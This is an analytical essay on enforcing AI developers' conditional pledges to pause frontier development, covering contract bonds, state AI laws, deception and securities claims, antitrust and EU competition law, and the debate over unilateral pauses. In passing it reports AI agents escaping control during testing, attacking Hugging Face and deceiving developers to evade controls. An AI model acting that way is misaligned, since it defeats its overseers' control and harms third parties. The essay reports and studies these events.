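A court may refuse to enforce the bond if it considers the payment a penalty. American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breach only if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. English courts are more flexible. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi*, a payment is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In the same judgment, the court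 upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had not shown a loss anywhere near that amount.

In the example, one breach costs each of the other four firms 1, or 4 in total. A bond of 3 is less than that, so it looks like compensation. But if the chance of detection falls below 37.5%, the bond has to exceed 4 to deter, and an American court may then call it a penalty. The $8 billion bond in the dollar example is harder to defend. If the offender's $4 billion in extra revenue all came from its rivals, the bond would be twice the sales they lost. The signatories would have to justify the other $4 billion by the increased danger, which nobody knows how to price. Courts allow more room when a loss is hard to prove, which helps the signatories a little.

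Putting the money in escrow doesn't avoid the rule, because the offender can sue to get it back. But the offender then has to bring the case and wait for the result without its money. The drafters could also call the payment a fee for early release. The English rule covers only payments for breach, and a firm that paid such a fee would not have broken the contract. But a company that expected to gain more than $8 billion by leaving could then pay the fee and leave.

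An injunction would often work better than damages. Courts in both countries can order a company to keep a promise not to do something, especially when damages would be a poor substitute. If the judge acted a tenth of the way through the period, and the developer could still withdraw its system, the gain from a breach would fall from 1.5 to 0.15. An injunction cannot undo the release of a model that the company has already published for download, and it does not bind a developer outside the court's jurisdiction.

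### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

California has made some unilateral promises enforceable. Its SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these larger developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that put a conditional pledge in its framework would be legally required to keep the pledge.

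The duty lasts only as long as the pledge does. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop the pledge and release its model before publishing either. The other signatories could not stop it under this law, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, as PolicyRisk notes.

The penalties are also small. Morrison Foerster (2025) put the maximum at $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. In the dollar example, where a company gains $4 billion by releasing early, 4,000 violations at the maximum penalty would cancel the gain.

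New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. The act's revenue threshold matches California's. The act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might eventually require companies to give notice before weakening their promises, which would support a conditional pledge more than a larger fine would.

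Companies have reportedly broken their own policies. In the week California's governor signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated a policy published the month before. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the model's "High" rating for hacking should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

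A law like this can also discourage the promises it enforces, because it lets each company decide how much to promise, and a developer with a vague framework is harder to sue than one with a precise pledge. Regulators also may not learn of a breach. Developers must report an incident to the state only if it causes injury, death or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, and KQED points out that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

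A promise to a public authority may be harder to abandon. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that state attorneys general obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured. A company that wanted to weaken such a commitment would have to face the officials who had asked for it. Developers could make their conditional pledges to the same officials.

### When a broken promise becomes a deception

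Even if no law requires a company to keep its pledge, the company can face legal action for misleading people about it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims that matter to customers. It began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company received 50 pages of demands for documents on subjects including security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

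California has sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, according to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replies that it published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

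Penalties under deception law can be larger than those under SB 53. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the maximum penalties for 400,000 customers would cancel the $4 billion gain in the dollar example.

A broken promise is not always deceptive. A company has a good defence against a deception claim if it meant its pledge when it made it and later announces openly that it will no longer follow it. Deception law works best against a developer that secretly breaks its pledge while telling its rivals and customers that it is complying. That is useful because retaliation works worst against secret breaches. But the law does little to stop a company from withdrawing publicly just before a profitable release.

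### Shareholders and directors

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added investors to the groups that can sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can claim damages for a materially false statement in the document that registers a share sale, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. A listed developer that falsely told the market it was keeping a pledge would run a real legal risk.

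But investors sue to recover what they lost when the share price fell. If a breach brings in billions and the shares rise, they have nothing to recover. Their claim has value only if an accident, a large fine or the loss of an $8 billion bond brings the price down, so it adds to other penalties but can't replace them.

Anthropic's registration statement also contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz interprets the statement to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development by itself. Shareholders would find it hard to argue that the company had promised them unilateral restraint.

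Directors' duties do more to allow a company to keep a pledge than to make it do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. Its directors can therefore defend a costly pause in court. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so rival developers and the public have no claim, and judges rarely overrule an informed decision made in good faith.

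Whether the pledge is only a contract or is also backed by a statute matters too. Delaware directors may break a contract and pay the damages if they decide that is good business, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law for profit. A $1 million fine under SB 53 could therefore restrain a board more than the amount suggests, if the directors would have to break the law deliberately and leave a record of it.

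In practice, Anthropic's founders would decide whether the company kept a pledge. Mowshowitz writes that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside shareholders could not easily replace the board, whether it kept an expensive pledge or broke it.

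## Whether competition law allows such agreements

A developer can enforce a rival's pledge in court only if the pledge was lawful, because American courts will not order a company to do what competition law forbids. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Five AI developers that sign a contract to keep their newest systems off the market are making such an agreement, whatever their motives.

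### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to hold back does not break it, however much its customers lose.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, which means the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed and the court won't consider the reasons for it. In serious cases, executives can go to prison.

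Felstead argues that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said such agreements are so likely to harm competition that courts ordinarily condemn them outright. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case, however, because college football teams can't play each other without agreeing on some things. AI developers can sell their products without agreeing on anything, so this exception doesn't obviously help them.

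Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole sum. Suppose five companies each have revenue of $10 billion a quarter, like the company in the earlier bond calculation, and a six-month pause makes their products worth 3% less to customers. Customers pay $100 billion over the six months and lose $3 billion in value, so they can claim $9 billion. Keeping the pledge could therefore cost a company more than forfeiting its $8 billion bond.

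### Safety as a defence

The developers would want to argue that they paused to prevent a catastrophe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price, and the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so defendants can't argue that it is too dangerous in their industry. The usual case for a joint pause in AI, that competition makes developers careless, is very close to the engineers' argument.

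A court could distinguish the two cases because the engineers banned bidding on every job, however simple, while a pause that starts when a model fails a test and ends when the model passes would be much narrower. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause of this kind more charitably, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. Developers could also argue that customers can't check a system's safety themselves, so a common test before release makes the market work better. But this argument supports a shared safety standard far better than it supports a halt to training.

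Judges also have reason to be suspicious of a pause. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial. Like their alleged agreement, a pause would have rivals agree on how fast to introduce new technology, although it is meant to make AI safer and the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier.

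One way to tell an honest pause from a cartel is to ask whether the firms would gain from it if there were no danger. In the five-developer example they would not, because without the safety benefit each firm would lose 2.5 by holding back. But suppose 2 of that 2.5 comes from losing customers to a rival that releases its system. If all five firms hold back, those customers have no such rival to move to, and each firm loses only 0.5. If each firm also saves 1 on computing power it would otherwise have bought to keep up, each gains 0.5 overall even if there is no danger. The contract would look the same in both cases, so a court would have to examine the firms' finances to tell which kind of pause it was.

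### Strong pledges make strong evidence

Felstead's most troubling point is that the features that might make a pause work, namely commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection, also prove that the companies have an agreement and show its terms. Price-fixing cartels need similar features because they also have to settle terms, detect cheating and punish it. Economists use the same retaliation formula as in the five-developer example to work out whether a cartel will last. An escrowed bond shows how seriously the firms took their promise, and an activation threshold shows that none of them meant to act alone.

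A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer a vague pledge without penalties, the kind rivals have the least reason to believe. This preference may help explain why the White House pledge of September 2026 made each company responsible for its own technology and did not make any company's duties conditional on another's.

Even OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it could have caused problems under competition law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the project would presumably have to agree to be assisted, and the two companies might then have illegally restricted output together.

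Uncertainty about the law can stop companies from cooperating even where a court would let them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only publicly released models in their 2025 joint safety exercise because they feared that doing more would attract regulators' attention. Felstead also reports that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

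### Designs from least to most risky

The legal risk depends heavily on how the developers arrange their restraint.

| Design | Legal risk in the US | What a plaintiff could use as evidence | How firmly it binds developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty to pause | Very low | Nothing, since the law requires the pause | Firmly |
| Independent pause | Very low | Nothing, if the decision is truly independent | Not at all |
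| Pledge that takes effect only after government clearance | Low to moderate, depending on the clearance | The signed pledge | Firmly, once cleared |
| Announcement that rivals choose to match | Moderate | The timing and wording of the announcements | Weakly |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | High | Matching contracts under which one firm's failed test stops the others | Fairly firmly |
| Formal pact | Highest | The pact | Firmly |

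Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor more defensible than a formal pact, since each developer deals only with the auditor. Such contracts are still risky. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toymakers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The toymakers didn't want to give up those sales unless their competitors did too, so the retailer passed assurances between them. The court accepted that the toymakers had in effect agreed with one another. An auditor that tells each developer the others have signed would also be passing assurances between competitors.

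A pledge that takes effect only after government clearance is the most promising design that developers could sign without a new law requiring them to pause. Merging companies already sign a contract first and complete the deal only after the authorities have reviewed it. An assurance contract could likewise require both five signatures and government approval before any developer had to hold back. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act.

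For now, the government can offer only limited reassurance. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would reduce a pact's legal risk, but it wouldn't bind customers or state attorneys general, who could still sue.

### Can a developer simply match a rival's pause?

A common suggestion is that developers can avoid the problem by acting in public and in turn. For example, Anthropic could announce a pause and OpenAI could respond by pausing too, without either having agreed to anything. American law gives this idea some support. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that similar conduct by competitors is not itself an agreement, so a petrol station, for example, may match the price on the sign across the road. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*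 (2007), the Court required plaintiffs to set out facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before their case can go ahead.

But companies can reach an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain asked eight film distributors to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas, in a letter that named all eight as recipients. They largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy, despite having no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the plan. Each knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on everyone joining. If an essay asked every leading developer to slow down and they all did, a court could likewise infer a conspiracy.

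Courts often ask whether each company had its own reasons to act as it did. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, a firm that holds back gives up 1.5 whatever the others do. If all five held back at once, a judge could reasonably suspect an understanding, because none of them would gain by doing so alone. In the assurance game, a firm that has seen its four rivals stop gains 2.5 by stopping too. Its conduct looks like an ordinary response to the market and is easier to defend, but developers in this position also have less need of a binding pledge.

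The wording of an announcement also matters, because a conditional one can look like an offer rather than a statement of what the company will do. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to stop competing for customers. Valassis settled the case. The FTC did not have to show that the rival had accepted, because the law it enforces covers more conduct than Section 1.

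In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute said that Anthropic expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did. The statement has the same conditional form, but it was part of a public debate about safety, so a case against Anthropic would be much weaker than the one against Valassis. A lawyer who wanted to reduce the risk would still tell the company to delete the condition and announce only its own plans.

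The suggestion therefore works for a measure that a company may want to adopt for its own reasons, such as evaluator access, but is much less dependable for an expensive pause.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies, a group of customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other US subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

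The plaintiffs treat the public exchange of 12 September as the main evidence of the agreement. They also point to the July staff petition, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the industry asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the companies' fears and said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

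A weakness of the complaint is that the companies promised each other so little. Altman's only specific promise was about evaluator access, and none of the three leaders who replied to Amodei named a speed, a date or a model to hold back. A signed assurance contract with a bond would have given the plaintiffs much better evidence. They would also have to show that subscribers lost something because of the agreement.

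No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. In a separate suit by ChatGPT users, a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But that claim concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing, so its dismissal is little guide to how a court would view a joint slowdown.

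### The dispute over an exemption

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. The guidelines had described some arrangements the agencies were unlikely to challenge. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI companies. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause.

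But guidelines can't change the law, and existing statutes don't cover a pause. One requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Another, from 2015, protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

In July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill modeled on the 2015 law, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI from antitrust law if their exclusive purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These risks include AI that helps people make biological weapons, escapes its operators' control, or improves itself in a way that makes such outcomes substantially more likely. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department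 which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

The five-firm contract in the example might qualify, but the signatories couldn't be certain. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that other purposes had played at most an insubstantial part. A market leader that benefits from halting the race might struggle to prove this.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include a hostile state developing AI that threatens US security. An administration that disliked a pause could argue that holding American developers back would help China, so the bill best protects an agreement that China has joined or one too short to affect the American lead.

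Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar text in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Latta's text protects companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the U.S. Senate bill expressly protects the agreement to delay. Latta's text also removes the protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Developers would be reluctant to rely on an exemption that an official could remove during a pause.

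The bill has bipartisan support. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) lists endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, among others. But the announcement presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and never mentions a pause, so the endorsements are better evidence of support for sharing threat information than for slowing down together.

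Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They had secured a narrow one earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In mid-November, competition experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption at all.

The companies haven't all asked for the same thing. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let rivals discuss a slowdown but might not let them carry one out. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase implies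 that the largest companies want to keep competitors out. Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

### Who has the better case

Supporters of a narrow exemption think legal doubt is already preventing useful cooperation. Just Security published an argument that a firm legal basis for collaboration would ease the pressure to release models too early and help companies stop rivals from copying their models. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI adds that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. This is a good reason to pass the bill even for people who doubt the companies' sincerity, because developers could no longer cite competition law as a reason for not signing a pledge.

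Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several thought courts could already use the rule of reason to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance or quickly answer requests for review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling might prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against competition.

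Confidence in existing law seems justified for shared tests, incident reports and safety standards. It is harder to justify for a pause, because a court that found the pause illegal per se would not apply the rule of reason. Guidance would reduce the chance of a case brought by the federal government, but customers and states could still sue, and a company's board has to consider those lawsuits too.

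Others think such agreements would create a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has historical precedent, and Anthropic's lead gave it a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down. But the objection is strongest against a broad, open-ended exemption. A pause that covered only models that had failed an independent test, expired after three months and left prices alone would give the companies little to exploit. Felstead similarly suggests that Congress could allow restrictions on output if they respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

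A law that required developers to pause when their models crossed a specified threshold would avoid most of the dispute, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would take the decision away from the companies and make a conditional pledge largely unnecessary. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation to an exemption, but on the grounds that the major developers have shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe.

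### The position in Europe

An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies elsewhere. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition in the EU, wherever the companies have their headquarters, and it expressly covers those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not allege price fixing, so an agreement to hold back technology can by itself be a cartel in Europe.

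An agreement can still be lawful in Europe if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. The Commission used to approve such agreements individually. In 2000 it allowed manufacturers with more than 95% of European washing machine sales to agree to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement restricted output for the public's benefit, and it covered nearly the whole industry, as a pact between frontier developers would.

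However, Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and they risk a fine of up to 10% of annual worldwide turnover if they are wrong. For the company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, that could be $4 billion. The Commission has since offered a soft safe harbour for standards that competitors set together, but only for sustainability. AI developers could ask it for informal guidance or argue that the washing machine decision covers their case by analogy. Neither would give them the certainty that a notified agreement had before 2004.

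### How a climate alliance came apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows that legal pressure can affect an agreement before any court has ruled on it. Banks founded the alliance in 2021 with United Nations support, and it grew to more than 140 members. They promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, but each bank set its own targets. The design was cautious by the standards of the table above, because it had no bond and no duty that depended on what other banks did.

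In 2022 the attorneys general of 19 American states demanded documents from six large US banks about their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Republican politicians accused climate alliances of operating as cartels. The six banks left within about a month of one another, between December 2024 and January 2025. Canadian banks followed, and then HSBC, Barclays and UBS. The alliance closed in October 2025, although no court had found it illegal.

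Competition law wasn't the only cause of the departures. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, several states had threatened to take their business away from banks that avoided fossil fuels, and some members may have welcomed an excuse to lend more to oil companies. The later departures also resemble the way conditional pledges unravel, because each exit left the remaining banks bearing the cost of restraint while fewer of their competitors did the same. But the legal threat was real. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed most of a case by several states to proceed, in which they accused three large asset managers of conspiring to reduce coal production.

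AI developers would be more exposed to competition claims than the banks. A formal pause restricts output much more directly than a lending target does, and in a group of five, one developer leaving on its lawyers' advice could be enough to end the pause. A bond would discourage signatories from leaving as soon as an attorney general sends a letter, but it would also give the attorney general better evidence against the agreement. The contract could instead specify that if a court or regulator orders one developer to stop complying, the duty lapses for all five on the same day. Until then, none of them could use the threat of a lawsuit as a reason to release its system.

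## Going first, waiting, and developers who stay outside

A contract has no effect if too few developers sign it, even if it is lawful, backed by bonds and overseen by a trusted adjudicator. Until enough do, every developer that has offered to stop if the others do can keep building. Critics conclude that "we will stop if everyone does" is an empty promise, or worse, because it gives a company a respectable reason to continue.

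Making a conditional pledge doesn't require a firm to give anything up, whether or not the firm is sincere. In September 2026 the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported, and none of them had to stop anything to do so.

A promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do can be just as empty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) quotes a line from Amodei's November essay saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't verify whether that condition has been met, because only Anthropic knows what it believes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A company that starts from that belief may never meet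 its own condition for stopping.

A developer can show it is sincere by giving something up before its rivals do. In the last weeks of 2026, people worried about AI argued at length about whether developers should do this.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argued against the idea that safety-minded people have a duty to stop regardless of what others do. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Alexander describes the view, a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if China doesn't.

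Alexander supports a mutual pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause keeps explaining that the United States and China would both slow the training of new systems, while people in both countries kept using existing ones, but the opponent keeps objecting to a pause by only one side.

Alexander's first choice, called Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. The fallback, Plan C, is a joint pause by the leading safety-minded firms:

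1. These firms get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is close to becoming superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They spend their joint lead on alignment research, with the help of the very advanced systems they have by then.
4. They release a system they hope is aligned just before the nearest careless rival catches up.

The case against stopping alone follows from this fallback. A global pause would be best, but it may never happen. Without one, much depends on which firms lead at the end. If the careful firms have already stopped, the careless ones lead, and nobody has time for safety. Alexander admits that Plan C is dangerous and has many details to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world without a global pause.

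The payoff table for the five developers understates this argument because it treats all rivals alike. A firm that stops alone loses business, and it also makes everyone else less safe if it would have used its lead more carefully than the firm that replaces it.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes an economic argument against pausing now. Precautions such as closer monitoring and delays are expensive, and companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and the whole field would compete more closely and take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes a pause now look premature. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

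Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the opposite presumption, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He grants that Plan A is best, that it will probably fail, and that the world should therefore prepare for both outcomes, but he doesn't think each person or company has to work on both. He thinks extreme versions of stopping can hurt the fallback, but he expects moderate ones to help even if the race goes on.

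In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the first step of Plan C. He argues that "we are the good guys, so we must get there first" leads to the same conduct as open racing. He asks what would happen if everybody reasoned this way. Each of the five developers might sincerely consider itself the careful one. All five would then speed up to gain a lead, planning to pause later, and each would get 0.

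*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Alexander accepts that the safety-minded firms may fail to agree on a pause. He argues that a side that has failed to strike a bargain shouldn't then surrender. Similarly, someone who wants every country to give up nuclear weapons can still oppose one country giving them up while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace answers with different comparisons. In one, a drug cartel arms itself to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government stopped the cartel, it would be very unlikely to reward the citizens.

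The two analogies differ on whether a careful developer's system protects people or endangers them. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack without exploding, but a superintelligent system that its developer can't control is dangerous whoever built it, and it doesn't deter anyone from building another. Alexander's analogy works if careful developers are much more likely than careless ones to keep control, and Pace's works if the difference is small. Nobody has measured that difference, and people on both sides say they are unsure.

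Plan C is also a conditional pledge, though so far a very incomplete one. Its trigger is the moment just before superintelligence, but no one has defined that moment or named the firms that would take part or the adjudicator that would tell them when to begin. Alexander says the plan needs, among other things, a way to make sure the firms spend their lead on safety. An assurance contract signed now would help with that. Without one, a firm that races today and promises to pause at the end gives up nothing now by making that promise, which is what the critics complain about.

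### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

Alexander's arguments are much stronger against stopping permanently than against stopping temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped training new frontier models, and perhaps also stopped smaller experiments on making models more capable. The developer would move the affected staff to alignment research and its products. If others didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

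The company would write its own definition of the pause to fit its existing teams, which is far easier than negotiating one that suits five companies. It would then offer to work with other companies and countries to adapt the definition. The pause would limit training but not releases, so the company would keep selling the models it already has.

Irving also challenges the common assumption that conditional pledges are easier to obtain than unilateral ones. A company that has made a conditional pledge must work out what its rivals are doing and how they will react, and Irving thinks companies seldom act on evidence that ambiguous. The argument for the assumption, which the payoffs in the example support, is that any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop if its rivals do.

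A company that makes a conditional pledge has to judge whether its rivals have met the condition, which it wouldn't need to do if it stopped by itself. Suppose Google has promised to stop training if OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenAI then cancels its largest training run but continues with hundreds of small experiments. Anthropic delays its next model but says it needs the time for security work. Google's board would have to decide whether its rivals had stopped, and managers who wanted to continue could reasonably argue that they hadn't.

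Irving's plan only postpones this difficulty, because the company must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. A lapse date makes that decision simpler. The company could announce that it will stop on 1 January and resume on 1 April unless at least two named rivals have signed a matching pause by then. A signature is much easier to recognise than a change in a rival's research. The date also prevents rivals from prolonging the company's pause by repeatedly promising to join next month. They have a strong incentive to do so, since each gains 1 from the company's restraint while giving up nothing.

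Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, wants the United States to do something similar. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

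### When going first pays

The five-developer example shows how much going first must raise the chance of a joint pause to be worthwhile. Suppose the payoffs in the table are for one month, and that without a pause all five developers carry on and get 0. A developer that stops alone for three months loses 1.5 a month, or 4.5 in total. A joint pause of 24 months is worth 2.5 a month to each developer, or 60 in total. Going first is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of the joint pause by more than 4.5/60, or 7.5 percentage points.

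The same sum for other periods gives the following minimum increases, in percentage points.

| Time spent holding back alone | Joint pause of 6 months | Joint pause of 12 months | Joint pause of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 60 | 30 | 15 |

A short stop in the hope of a long pause is worthwhile even if the pause is unlikely to follow, but less so if some firms stay out. If only four developers join the 24-month pause, each gets a payoff of 36, and a three-month stop has to raise the chance of that pause by 12.5 percentage points to break even. If only three join, each gets 12, and the stop has to raise the chance by 37.5 points.

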